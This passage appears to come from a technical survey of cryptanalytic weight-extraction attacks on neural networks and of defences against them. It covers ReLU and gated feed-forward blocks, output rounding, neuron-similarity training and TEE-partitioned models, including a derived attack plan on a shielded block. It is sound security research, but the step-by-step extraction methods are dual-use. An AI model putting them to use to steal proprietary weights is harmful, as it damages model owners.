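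A second method uses Freeze to check whether the attacker has found every neuron in the layer. If they have, they can move one neuron while holding the rest still, and the output stays the same on exactly one side of its switching point. If they have missed a neuron, they cannot hold it still, so the output changes on both sides. This works only if the network does not widen.

The attacker also has to know which hidden layer is the last, and can recognise it by its constant output coefficients. They can then guess its width and check the guess with a linear relation that holds across the whole input space only when the width is right.

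The attacker partially repeats the weight recovery for every guess, so the added work grows linearly with the number of guesses. The paper reports complete extractions of ReLU networks, including some with widening layers, but still assumes raw outputs, free choice of inputs and 64-bit arithmetic. For the hard-label setting, Carlini and colleagues suggested a simpler approach in an extended version of their paper. The attacker collects dual points, counts the neurons they reveal in each layer, and stops when no unexplained points remain.

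Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, extend hard-label extraction to recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly to a sequence.

### Gated blocks and the rest of a language model

Many current language models use gated feed-forward blocks, which none of the methods above can recover. Each hidden unit calculates two weighted sums of the input, a gate g and a value u, and outputs φ(g)·u, where φ is usually SiLU or GELU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) recovers such blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by querying the blocks directly.

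The attacker first searches the Hessians for the directions of the gate weights, but this doesn't reveal their signs or sizes. The attacker then compares the outputs for an input x and its negative, −x. Suppose that at x, a SiLU unit's gate has the weighted sum g = 2, and the gate's output is multiplied by a second weighted sum, u = 3. The unit's output is about 5.28 at x and 0.72 at −x, where g and u both change sign. Half the sum of these outputs is 3, and half the difference is about 2.28. If the gate weights had the opposite sign, half the sum would be −3 but half the difference would still be about 2.28. The attacker can therefore use the differences to find the sizes and the remaining weights without knowing any signs, and then find the signs by solving a linear system based on the sums of the outputs.

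Shi and Fu use very small and very large inputs to separate the size of the gate weights from the other weights. Doubling the gate weights makes half the difference about four times as large for small inputs but twice as large for large ones.

The table shows their results when the blocks computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

| Model | Part of the block recovered | Hidden units | Median relative error |
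| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | all 1,024 inputs, 128 of 1,024 outputs | 3,072 | 3.9 × 10^−8 to 8.8 × 10^−6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 256 of 2,048 inputs, 128 outputs | 8,192 | 2.0 × 10^−3 |
| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | all inputs and outputs | 6,912 | 4.9 × 10^−3 |

A full run on some Qwen layers took about 28.5 million queries. The attacker must know the block's dimensions and activation function, and the block must have no biases. Shi and Fu ran the attack once on each target and measured errors on random inputs rather than on values that occur when the model processes text.

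No published attack of this kind appears to recover the weights of an attention layer. Attention multiplies values computed from different parts of the input and passes the products through a softmax, so its output is neither piecewise linear nor a sum of separate neurons.

Normalisation layers are another obstacle. They rescale a vector according to the spread of its entries, which makes the function curve everywhere. Hasan and Vassilev show that if the attacker's queries pass through a normalisation layer first, its curvature mixes with that of the feed-forward block. They avoid this by querying the block after normalisation. Adding the block's input back to its output, as transformers do, does not cause this problem because the addition is linear.

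According to Shi and Fu, nobody has yet found how to work out a single block's responses from a complete model's final outputs. Attackers can recover one part of a language model through an ordinary programming interface, the final matrix, which turns internal values into scores for each possible next token. Carlini and other researchers did this in 2024, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Direct access to a block is more realistic when an operator splits a model between machines or runs its modules separately, the situation Hasan and Vassilev consider.

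## Rounding, low-precision arithmetic and defences

Most of the results so far come from networks that compute in 64-bit arithmetic and return unrounded outputs. Networks on graphics processors commonly use 16-bit numbers, and a provider can easily round the outputs. Either change makes slopes harder to measure, and the attack calculates its first estimate of every weight from slopes.

### An error budget for one slope

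To measure a slope, the attacker queries two inputs at a distance s on either side of a starting point, subtracts the outputs and divides by 2s. If rounding changes each output by up to u, the difference is off by up to 2u, so the slope is off by up to

2u / 2s = u/s.

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant bits, so its rounding error grows with its size. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* explains that neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 2^−10 apart between 1 and 2, but 2^−7 apart between 8 and 16. Rounding to the nearest of these numbers changes a value by at most half the gap, so for outputs of about 1, u is roughly 2^−11 in 16-bit arithmetic, 2^−24 in 32-bit and 2^−53 in 64-bit.

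| Arithmetic | Slope error with s = 2^−10 | Slope error with s = 2^−17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit | 2^−43 | 2^−36 |
| 32-bit | 2^−14 | 2^−7 |
| 16-bit | 2^−1 | 2^6 |

The shorter step is close to 10^−5, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* found that no step of that size crossed the boundaries of two first-layer neurons. In 64-bit arithmetic, either step leaves plenty of precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, even the longer step gives an error of about 6 × 10^−5, which exceeds the tolerance of about 10^−5 for matching partial signatures. In 16-bit arithmetic, the longer step can give a measured slope anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 when the true slope is 1. The shorter step is impossible if the network also stores its inputs in 16 bits, because an input between 1 and 2 cannot change by less than 2^−10.

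### Longer steps and averaging

Longer steps help, as the formula implies, but only while no neuron switches between the two inputs. Suppose the toy network rounds its output to two decimal places. At the origin, only z1 is on, and the true slope along x1 is 6.

| Step to each side | Rounded outputs | Measured slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | 3.00 and 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 2.99 and 3.01 | 10 |
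| 0.5 | 0.00 and 6.00 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.00 and 9.00 | 4.5 |

With a step of 0.5, rounding can change the slope by at most 0.01. A step of 1 crosses the boundary of z1 at x1 = −0.5, so the result mixes two slopes. Networks with more neurons usually have smaller linear pieces, so a long step is more likely to cross a boundary.

Averaging has a similar limit. The same input always gives the same rounded output, so repeating a query gives no new information. The attacker can instead measure at many different inputs on one flat piece. If the rounding errors vary irregularly between these inputs, averaging n measurements reduces the error by a factor of about √n. Reducing the error in a slope from 2^−1 to 2^−14 would then take 2^26 measurements, or about 67 million. If the steps are so short that the rounded output stays at 3.00, every measured slope is 0, and so is the average, however many measurements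 the attacker takes.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect that the number of bits of precision required for an attack grows only polynomially with the size of the network. An attacker can use more bits in their own calculations but can't increase the precision of the answers they receive.

### Rounding only the final output

Rounding is an old defence against model extraction. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested it against attacks that solve for a model's parameters using the class probabilities the model returns. Rounding these probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than an attack using only labels.

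In a 2026 report for an MIT cryptography course, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested rounding as a defence against the 2020 attack. Their networks compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round only the final output, to a multiple of 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits.

Noman and colleagues ran the original attack code on three small architectures, training each from three random seeds. The code extracted eight of the nine networks without rounding and none with N = 32 or less. The rounding step at N = 32 is about 5 × 10^−10, which is larger than the output differences the code relies on (about 10^−11 or less). On average, this rounding changed the outputs by about one part in 10^10, which few users would notice. The change is about a million times larger than the noise of 64-bit arithmetic, although Noman and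 colleagues describe it as smaller.

They then designed an attack for rounded outputs. Along a line, the rounded output is a staircase with steps of equal, known height, so the attacker can estimate the slope by counting the steps between two inputs. The attack starts with two inputs close together and moves them apart until their outputs differ by at least 64 steps, which limits the error in the slope to about 1.5%. It also queries the midpoint to check for a bend. As before, the differences between slopes on neighbouring linear pieces give the weights.

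The method fails when the rounding is too coarse for the size of the flat pieces. With the toy output rounded to 0.01, the attacker reaches 64 steps by moving about 0.05 to each side of the origin. With the output rounded to 0.1, they would have to move more than 0.5, which would take them past the point where z1 switches. The attack can work with as few as four steps, but the error can then reach 25%.

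The table combines the results for two architectures, 20-10-1 and 40-20-1, with three seeds each. The original attack's results also include a 10-15-15-1 network.

| Bits N | Average relative change in output | Original attack | Adapted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 10^−10 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 20 | – | – | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | – | – | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 5 × 10^−6 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 10^−3 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
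| 4 | a few percent | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The adapted attack counts as successful if the copy's average error, divided by the average size of the output, is less than 0.5. This is lenient, since a copy that always returned zero would have an error of 1. The best copies at N = 32 had errors of about 10^−4, far larger than those of the 2020 attack on unrounded outputs. Rounding alone doesn't explain the difference, because at N = 32 two inputs 0.1 to either side of a point would give the slope to within about 2 × 10^−9. The attack stops moving the inputs apart once it has counted 64 steps.

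Noman and colleagues conclude that a defender is safe at 16 bits or fewer, but their preliminary test on one network with two hidden layers (10-15-15-1) contradicts this. The copy's error was 0.117 at 32 bits, 0.122 at 16 bits and 0.114 at 8 bits, and the attack failed only at 4 bits. Since the error barely changed between 32 and 8 bits, something other than rounding must have limited it. The threshold between 16 and 18 bits therefore applies to this version of the attack on small networks with one hidden layer, and could differ for another attack or architecture.

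Rounding also increases the number of queries an attack needs. On an 80-40-1 network, the adapted attack used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits and 12.2 million at 18 bits. At 16 bits it used 31.5 million and still failed, with an error of 0.68. For comparison, the 2020 attack extracted a 784-128-1 network, about 30 times larger, using three million queries that returned unrounded outputs. Noman and colleagues suggest combining rounding with rate limits or query monitoring but did not measure the effect of either combination.

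Rounding a network's output can make extraction much harder, but the neurons still switch at the same inputs. Returning only a class label is an extreme form of rounding, and hard-label attacks recover weights from labels alone, though so far mostly in small networks or in tests of single steps of the attack.

### Low precision inside the network

A designer can also store the weights with fewer bits while keeping the calculations in 64-bit arithmetic. This changes the weights slightly, but the network is still exactly piecewise linear, so an attacker can recover the rounded weights. Noman and colleagues found that the original attack worked almost perfectly with 16-bit weights and failed with 8-bit ones. They did not round the output in this test, so missing output digits can't explain the failure. Foerster and colleagues list high-precision weights among the requirements of the 2020 attack,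 but the 16-bit result suggests that the precision of the calculations matters more.

Calculating in 16 bits is different because the network rounds after every operation. Suppose a neuron's running sum is 8 and its next input is 1. With a weight of 1, the new sum is 9. With the next larger 16-bit weight, 1.0009765625, the exact sum is 9.0009765625, which also rounds to 9, so the two weights have the same effect on this input.

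When a network rounds only its final output, the attacker sees an exact piecewise linear function rounded to steps of one known height. If every layer rounds instead, each neuron's output is a step function, and later layers combine these in weighted sums, so the steps in the final output no longer have one known height. Small changes in the input may also disappear before they reach the output.

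*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* states that the polynomial-time attacks don't apply to its networks, which are convolutional, have layers that widen, and use 16-bit arithmetic. It did not test any of these attacks. Convolutional or widening layers don't prevent extraction by themselves, as attacks on such networks have shown. The 16-bit arithmetic is a stronger objection, because rounding error leaves almost no precision for measuring small jumps in the slope.

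Rounding to 16 bits removes information about the weights. In the paper's experiments, replacing a typical weight with the next larger or smaller 16-bit value left the product unchanged on about 25% of inputs. The simulated power-analysis attack uses every running sum, which provides far more information than an output does. Even with 150,000 noise-free recordings, the attack did not recover all the weights of the eight-layer network exactly, though 5,000 were enough to match the network's accuracy.

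A query-only attacker might be able to approximate a 16-bit network without recovering its exact weights, but no such attack appears to have been published. In 2020, Chabanne and colleagues proposed testing weight-recovery attacks on low-precision networks.

### Adding layers that create misleading creases

In 2020, Chabanne and colleagues proposed a defence that interferes with the search for critical points. They insert small convolutional networks, called parasitic layers, between the layers of the original network. Each one returns nearly the same values it receives, so the predictions hardly change, but its ReLUs create extra critical points that the attacker has to separate from the original network's.

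A network trained only to copy its input can do so without creating useful creases. For example, ReLU(z + 100) − 100 equals z for every z above −100, so its only crease is at z = −100, where an attacker is unlikely to look. To prevent this, Chabanne and colleagues train the parasitic layers to add a fixed random offset to each value, and force their biases to be zero or very small. The layers then can't produce the offset just by shifting every value, so they must bend the function within the normal range of inputs.

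The defence was tested on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using the MNIST digits. Adding one parasitic network of four layers reduced accuracy from 98.78% to between 98.50% and 98.70%. In a version of LeNet with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, accuracy went from 99.11% to between 96.64% and 99.24%, depending on where the layers were inserted and how they were trained.

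They altered 200 images slightly so that the original network mislabelled them, then checked how many no longer fooled the protected network. With one parasitic network, between 12% and 39% stopped working, and with several, as many as 43% did. The researchers did not run an extraction attack, so these results show that the decision boundaries moved, but not that the weights became harder to calculate.

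An attacker who wants a working copy can treat the protected network as a deeper network and extract all of it, without separating the real layers from the parasitic ones. The extra depth may still protect the network, because each added layer can reduce the attacker's degrees of freedom and carry errors forward. Hiding the extra layers gives less protection than in 2020, because newer attacks can reveal a convolutional architecture through the zeros in the recovered weights. Chabanne and colleagues also suggest switching between different parasitic layers from query to query, which would make the answers inconsistent, but their experiments use fixed layers.

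### Training neurons to be alike

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented the first defence tested against a cryptanalytic extraction attack. It targets signature recovery by making the neurons of a layer similar. During training, they add a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = original loss + λ · (sum of squared differences between neurons' weights).

A larger λ makes the neurons more alike but can reduce accuracy. The finished network has the same size and speed as an unprotected one. Kurian and Aysu argue that protecting the first layer is enough, because the attacker needs that layer to calculate the inputs to the second.

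They expected similar neurons to switch together, so that the jump in the gradient would mix their weights. Their worked example uses two neurons with identical weights and concludes that the attacker gets the wrong signature. In fact, the signature is right. Suppose both neurons in the toy network had the weights (2, −1) and the same bias, with outgoing weights of 3 and −2. The jump would be

3·(2, −1) − 2·(2, −1) = (2, −1),

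which is a multiple of the true weights. The attacker would find one neuron where the network has two, but that neuron computes the same function as the pair.

Neurons that are similar but not identical can cause an error, but only if both switch within the same step. If the second neuron's weights were (2, −1.01), the jump across both boundaries would be (2, −0.98). The ratio of its entries is −0.49, while the true ratios are −0.5 and −0.505.

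Kurian and Aysu estimate the attack's chance of success as the share of inputs at which exactly one neuron in the least similar pair is on. For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, the defence reduced this estimate from 0.74 to 0.0017. But the attacker starts exactly on one neuron's boundary and can take a step too short to reach the other's, so the attack doesn't depend on random inputs landing between the two. The calculation also leaves out the biases, which can separate the boundaries of two neurons with identical weights.

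The defence changed the accuracy of the MNIST networks by between −0.92% and +0.83%. Kurian and Aysu tested it against the unmodified attack of Foerster and colleagues. The attack extracted the unprotected networks in between 14 minutes and four hours, but did not extract any protected one within 48 hours. These times probably cover only the first layer, because the parameter count given for the 16-neuron-wide networks is 12,560, the number in the first layer, whether they have two, three or eight hidden layers. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that the defence doesn't improve theoretical security, but say that it makes critical points harder to find in practice.

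*Breaking TraintoDefend* found that the obstacle was the attack's original rule for grouping signatures, which connected signatures from different neurons. The individual signatures were sound, because small steps still isolated single neurons. In each of the four networks in the table below, the false connections involved every neuron in the first layer. The paper's replacement rule separated the signatures of different neurons.

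| Protected network | False connections under the original rule | Critical points used with the new rule | Relative error with the new rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 784-8(2)-1 | 83 | 27 | 2^−24.0 |
| 784-16(2)-1 | 337 | 52 | 2^−23.8 |
| 784-32(2)-1 | 12,338 | 97 | 2^−23.7 |
| 784-64(2)-1 | 50,074 | 200 | 2^−22.3 |

The new rule recovered every first-layer signature in these networks and in two deeper ones, which have three and eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. The original rule recovered none in any of the six networks. The tests used Kurian and Aysu's published models, so a weaker version of the defence can't explain the difference.

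The experiments cover only the first layer's signatures. The first layer's signs are unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since 784 inputs give the attacker enough control to solve for the signs of up to 64 neurons. Similar weights would make the equations less precise, but 64-bit outputs are precise enough to tolerate this. Deeper layers remain difficult with or without the defence.

Making the neurons still more alike would not necessarily help the defender. If two neurons have nearly the same weights and biases, an attacker can replace them with one and lose little accuracy. If only their weights are similar, their boundaries lie apart, and the attacker can separate them with a short enough step.

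Training neurons to be alike could work better when combined with rounding, which forces the attacker to take longer steps. When *Breaking TraintoDefend* increased the step size to 10^−3, about 3.4% of steps in the 64-neuron-wide network crossed more than one first-layer boundary. At that rate, the attacker could probably discard the mixed measurements from these steps because they would rarely match one another. Coarser rounding would require longer steps and produce more mixed measurements. Nobody appears to have tested the two defences together.

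## A shielded block whose inputs the attacker can choose

On a phone or a PC, the device's owner can read every weight outside protected memory. A TEE can hide the weights, but it lacks a fast graphics processor (GPU). *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown from running a whole network inside a TEE at up to 50 times. Many designers therefore shield only part of the network and run the rest on an ordinary GPU.

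### What designers shield and what leaves the TEE

Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published schemes into five groups and tested one from each:

- DarkneTZ shields deep layers, those nearest the output. In the tested version, only the final classification layer ran in the TEE.
- Serdab shields shallow layers, in this case the first four.
- Magnitude shields the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, together with the ReLUs.
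- SOTER shields randomly chosen intermediate layers, 20% of the total, and multiplies the other layers by a scalar to conceal their weights.
- ShadowNet shields the ReLUs and runs the convolutions outside the TEE with transformed and reordered weights.

The choice also depends on the hardware. According to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), the smallest TEEs have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory, and each crossing between the TEE and the rest of the device takes time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, describes a scheme that keeps little more than the scaling factors of an 8-bit network in the TEE and runs the 8-bit operations outside.

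Unless the designer masks it, what the owner sees at the boundary depends on which layers the TEE runs. A scheme that shields the last layers can return just a label, but a shielded block in the middle has to return its whole output vector, usually hundreds of numbers, because the public layers after it need every entry.

Other designs also send weights across the boundary. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes language-model schemes in which the TEE transforms the private weights, the GPU multiplies by the transformed weights, and the TEE recovers the original layer's result. The owner can observe everything on the GPU. *Amulet* (2025) describes an earlier scheme, Slalom, which masks the activations with a one-time pad (random numbers used only once) before the GPU processes them. Slalom does not hide the weights of the linear layers, so Zhang and colleagues excluded it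 as a defence against model theft.

### Training a substitute from public models

The attack that Zhang and colleagues used against these schemes does not look for creases. It trains a substitute:

1. Work out the architecture and download a public pre-trained model with the same or an equivalent one.
2. Copy the exposed weights of the target into the matching places. For ShadowNet, first use the public model to undo the obfuscation.
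3. Query the target for labels and train the substitute on them, using fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples.

They tested three image-classifier architectures on four datasets. The table gives the substitute's accuracy for one of the twelve combinations, ResNet18 (an 18-layer network) on CIFAR-10. The last column is the average over all twelve, after dividing each accuracy by the accuracy the attacker achieves when the TEE shields the whole model.

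| Protection | Substitute's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Average relative accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.91% | 4.28 |
| ShadowNet | 91.58% | 4.28 |
| Serdab | 93.94% | 4.03 |
| DarkneTZ | 87.55% | 3.92 |
| Magnitude | 89.92% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | 92.61% | 3.76 |
| TEESlice | 31.40% | 1.23 |
| Whole model shielded | 19.88% | 1.00 |

The five existing schemes gave little protection. The ratios are large partly because the attacker had few queries, so the substitute reached only 11% to 49% accuracy when the whole model was shielded. But under these schemes the substitute also came close to the accuracy of an unprotected model in most cases, and that comparison doesn't depend on the fully shielded baseline.

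Shielding more layers helps only when the TEE runs most of the network. Schemes with adjustable shielding had to move an average of 82% to 95% of the computation into the TEE to reduce the attack to the level of full shielding. The amount needed was also hard to predict. For one architecture, DarkneTZ needed 100% on CIFAR-10 but 39% on another dataset.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to training the model before partitioning it, because training on private data changes every layer, including those the designer later exposes. Their scheme, TEESlice, keeps the weights of a public model fixed and trains small additional layers, or slices, on the private data. Only the slices and the non-linear layers run in the TEE, which put about 5% of the computation there. In *TEESlice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the scheme to language models adapted with LoRA, which adds small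 trainable matrices to a fixed public model. In their updated tests of the older schemes, the relative accuracy was between 3.85 and 4.56, compared with 4.57 for an unprotected model.

These experiments measure how well a substitute performs, not whether the attacker learned the shielded weights. If a block behaves much like the corresponding layers of a public model, an attacker can replace it without knowing any of its weights exactly. A scheme can also resist a substitute trained on a few hundred labels but still expose its weights to an attacker who can send millions of chosen vectors to the block. Only the ShadowNet result comes close to weight recovery. The attacker recovered 95% of the obfuscated weights, but did so by using the public model rather than the block's behaviour.

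### When the block accepts any vector

If the TEE accepts any activations and returns the block's output unmasked, the attacker can bypass the public prefix and submit any vector directly to the block. The attacker can then treat the block as a short standalone network with many inputs and outputs, and the size of the surrounding model does not affect the attack.

TEESlice prevents this in two ways. First, it masks the activations so that the GPU never receives their true values. Suppose the TEE uses the GPU to multiply 5 by a public weight of 3. The TEE adds a random number, here 254, and sends the GPU the remainder after division by 257, which is 2. The GPU returns 3·2 = 6. The TEE subtracts 3·254 = 762 to get −756, then adds 3·257 = 771 to get 15.

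Masking alone does not stop tampering, because if the GPU returns 7, the TEE obtains 16. The second measure, Freivalds' algorithm, detects this. For a layer with weight matrix W, the TEE chooses a random vector s and computes W·s in advance. When the GPU returns a result for the input h, the TEE checks that the result multiplied by s equals h multiplied by W·s. For a layer with 512 inputs and outputs, this check takes about a thousand multiplications, while recomputing the matrix product would take 262,144. If the TEE checks every result, the owner can influence the slices only through the network's own input.

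Without such checks, the owner can apply the crease-based attacks to the block. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on a ReLU block inside a partitioned model, so the following analysis is derived from published results for similar networks.

### One jump gives a neuron's weights on both sides

Take a block with one hidden layer,

y = C·ReLU(Wx + b) + a.

Each row of W holds one neuron's incoming weights, and the matching column of C holds its outgoing weights. When neuron k switches, the Jacobian jumps by

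c_k·w_kᵀ,

the neuron's outgoing weights times its incoming weights. This is the column-times-row product that Abad and colleagues derive for any ReLU layer. It is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. In a block with one hidden layer, that layer is both the first and the last, so the rows of the jump give the neuron's incoming weights and the columns give its outgoing weights.

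Give the toy network a second output, ReLU(z1) + 4·ReLU(z2). The jump at (0, 1), written row by row, is

[[6, −3], [2, −1]] = (3, 1)ᵀ·(2, −1).

This is the same as for the earlier second output, because z2 is off there. At (1, 1), where z2 switches, the jump is [[−2, −2], [4, 4]], which is (−2, 4)ᵀ·(1, 1). An attacker who takes (1, −1/2) as the first neuron's incoming weights gets (6, 2) as its outgoing weights. The scale of the outgoing weights compensates for the scale of the incoming weights, so the attacker doesn't need a separate step for the output layer.

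With several outputs, the attacker can also catch mistakes in the search. On the line x2 = 1, the first output gave a false critical point at t = −0.5 because the attacker had missed two bends. The second output is 0 up to t = 0, then 2t, then 6t − 4 after t = 1. Its outer pieces, when extended, meet at t = 2/3, where they predict an output of 0. The real output there is 4/3, so the attacker can tell that the interval contains more than one bend.

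Abad and colleagues tested the rank-one calculation on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. They used singular value decomposition to find the rank-one matrix closest to the measured jump. With 32-bit arithmetic, this reduced the error in the estimated weight direction by a factor of about 13 for random networks and 18 for trained ones, compared with reading a single row of the same jump, and required no additional queries. If the measured jump is far from rank one, the attacker has probably crossed more than one boundary. Low precision still limits the method. With 16-bit arithmetic, only about 1% to 2% of attempted crossings were usable.

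### Signs from what is left over

The attacker now knows each neuron up to its sign, and can find the signs from the identity

ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u.

*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) shows that a neuron and its rescaled copy cancel exactly if the copy's sign is right, and that the neuron's affine function w·x + b remains if the sign is wrong.

A wrong sign does not change the outgoing weights the attacker calculates, because reversing the incoming weights also swaps the two sides of the jump. If the copy g has some neurons the wrong way round, its error is therefore

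f(x) − g(x) = Σ c_k·u_k(x) + a,

where the sum runs over the wrong neurons, u_k is the true value of neuron k before its ReLU, and a is the output bias. Every u_k is affine in x, so the error has no creases, however many signs are wrong.

Suppose the attacker has recovered z1 correctly but has −z2 in place of z2. The table compares the two-output toy network with this copy.

| Input | True outputs | Copy's outputs | Difference |
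| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (−1, 9) | (4, −8) |
| (1, 0) | (9, 3) | (7, 7) | (2, −4) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−2, 4) | (2, −4) |

The difference changes by (−2, 4) along each coordinate, so its slopes form the matrix [[−2, −2], [4, 4]]. Each wrong neuron contributes the negative of its recovered outgoing weights times its recovered incoming weights. Let t1 and t2 be 1 for a wrong sign and 0 for a right one. Then

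[[−2, −2], [4, 4]] = −t1·[[6, −3], [2, −1]] − t2·[[2, 2], [−4, −4]].

The only solution is t1 = 0 and t2 = 1, so the attacker flips the second neuron.

The last-hidden-layer method of Canales-Martínez and colleagues relies on the same cancellation but uses a single output, which is a problem when the block has more hidden neurons than inputs. For example, the ReLU feed-forward blocks in the original 2017 transformer have 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden neurons and 512 outputs. With one output, the remainder is an affine function of 512 variables, which has only 513 coefficients, including the constant. Linear equations therefore cannot determine all 2,048 signs, however many inputs the attacker tries.

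With all 512 outputs, the remainder contains 512·513 = 262,656 numbers, far more than the 2,048 signs and 512 output biases. In exact arithmetic, five inputs in general position would be enough, since each provides 512 equations. A few more would reduce the effect of rounding error. Each unknown t must be 0 or 1, so the attacker can also round each computed t to the nearest whole number.

### A copy with an extra linear path

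An attacker who only wants a working copy can skip this calculation if the copy may have a linear path from its inputs to its outputs, because that path can correct every wrong sign at once. *Normal Alignment* (2026) says that a wrong sign "cannot be absorbed through ReLU", but this matters only if the copy must have the same architecture as the original.

The attacker gives each neuron an arbitrary sign, measures the remainder, and adds it to the copy. In the toy example, the remainder is (−2x1 − 2x2 + 4, 4x1 + 4x2 − 8). At (2, 1), the copy with −z2 returns (12, 4) and the remainder is (−2, 4). Their sum is the true output, (10, 8). For the larger block, the path that computes the remainder adds 262,144 weights to about 2.1 million, an increase of one eighth.

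*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) uses a similar construction to prove that a polynomial number of queries is enough for any network with one hidden layer. The algorithm keeps both orientations of each candidate neuron, then finds the coefficients by linear regression. The approximation in the theorem also includes an affine function, which accounts for groups of neurons too similar to separate. The theorem allows more neurons than inputs, as in the 512-2048-512 block, but guarantees only a small average squared error on normally distributed inputs.

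The linear path also helps the attacker if the TEE limits the range of vectors it accepts. A neuron that is on throughout the allowed range never switches, so the attacker cannot find it, but it acts as an affine function there and becomes part of the remainder the attacker measures. A neuron that is off throughout the range contributes nothing. The copy is therefore exact for every vector the TEE accepts.

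Many networks already have a linear path around a block, called a skip connection, that adds the block's input to its output. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assume that their target has none. If the TEE returns x + F(x), an attacker who knows the connection can subtract x to get F(x). The jumps are the same even without the subtraction, because the skip connection has the same slope on both sides of every boundary.

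If the TEE instead adds an unknown linear map, the attacker cannot separate it from the remainder. The true signs then have no observable effect, because reversing a neuron and adjusting the linear map gives exactly the same function. The copy with the extra path is still correct.

### Counting the queries

Measuring a Jacobian of the 512-2048-512 block takes 513 queries, one at a starting point and one for each input coordinate. Two Jacobians per neuron take 1,026 queries, so all 2,048 neurons take 2,101,248, or about 2^21. For 784 inputs, the same formula gives 1,570 queries per neuron, which is the number Abad and colleagues report.

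The search for critical points adds comparatively few queries. Each neuron switches once on a long enough line, so with about three intervals per neuron and five queries per interval, the search takes about 31,000 queries, or roughly 2^15. This assumes that few bends lie extremely close together.

For comparison, the 2020 attack used about three million queries on a network with about a twentieth as many parameters. Milli and colleagues' bound for ordinary queries would be about eight million here, before any constant factor, but their theorem doesn't cover a block with more neurons than inputs.

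The block runs on the attacker's own device, so no online service limits the query rate. At an assumed 1,000 queries per second, 2^21 queries would take about 35 minutes.

The attacker may need fewer queries. Neighbouring critical points on the line share a linear region, so measuring one Jacobian in each of the 2,049 regions takes about 2^20 queries. The attacker can save more by using the slopes measured during the search. At each bend, the slopes of all the outputs along the line change by a multiple of the switching neuron's outgoing weights. Once the attacker knows these changes for every bend, the difference between two distant Jacobians can give the incoming weights of many neurons.

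On the line x2 = 1 in the toy network, the slopes of the two outputs change by (6, 2) at the first bend and by (−2, 4) at the second. The Jacobian is zero to the left of both bends and [[4, −5], [6, 3]] to the right. The attacker solves

[[6, −2], [2, 4]]·W = [[4, −5], [6, 3]]

and gets the rows (1, −1/2) and (1, 1), the signatures of both neurons. In the larger block, 512 outputs can separate at most 512 neurons at a time. Dividing the line into four stretches of 512 bends would require five Jacobians, or 2,565 queries, and the search would become the main cost. Shorter stretches would make the equations less sensitive to measurement errors. A missed bend could spoil all the weights calculated from its stretch, and nobody appears to have tested this shortcut.

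Badly placed creases could also increase the cost of the search. Chen, Klivans and Meka give the example

ReLU(x − p) + ReLU(x − p − d) − ReLU(2x − 2p − d),

which is zero everywhere except for a small bump between p and p + d. Halving an interval gives no clue to where the bump is, so finding it takes on the order of 1/d queries. To hide three neurons this way in a block with 512 outputs, their effects would have to cancel in every output, which is unlikely with ordinary trained weights.

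### Two or more hidden layers

If the block has a second hidden layer, a wrong sign in the first no longer leaves an affine error in the output, because the leftover term passes through another ReLU. In the two-layer toy network, z3 is ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 3. An attacker who has −z1 in place of z1 would have to write it as

ReLU(−z1) + ReLU(z2) + 2x1 − x2 − 2.

The copy therefore needs a linear path into the second hidden layer. Cross-layer extraction, which Ito and colleagues use for neurons that are always on, already includes linear terms of this kind. An attacker could in principle include them for every neuron and postpone finding the first layer's signs. In a block with 512 inputs, this adds 512 unknown weights to each second-layer neuron and makes it harder to tell which critical points belong together.

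The jumps are still rank one, but their rows directly give the incoming weights only for first-layer neurons, and their columns give the outgoing weights only for neurons in the last hidden layer. With exactly two hidden layers, the rows and columns help the attacker sort the critical points by neuron. Points with matching rows probably belong to the same first-layer neuron, and points with matching columns probably belong to the same second-layer neuron. Abad and colleagues caution that this sorting is not guaranteed to work, and their experiments cover only one hidden layer.

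Widening also leaves too few equations at a single critical point to determine a second-layer neuron's visible weights. In a 512-2048-2048-512 block, about 1,024 first-layer neurons are on at a typical input, but the attacker has at most 512 degrees of freedom, so one point provides only about half the equations needed. Each point adds 512 equations from the slopes and one from its position, but also one unknown factor. The neuron has 2,048 incoming weights and a bias, so four points give just as many equations as unknowns, and the attacker needs at least five to confirm that they belong to the same neuron. Matching columns could identify those five without searching every combination.

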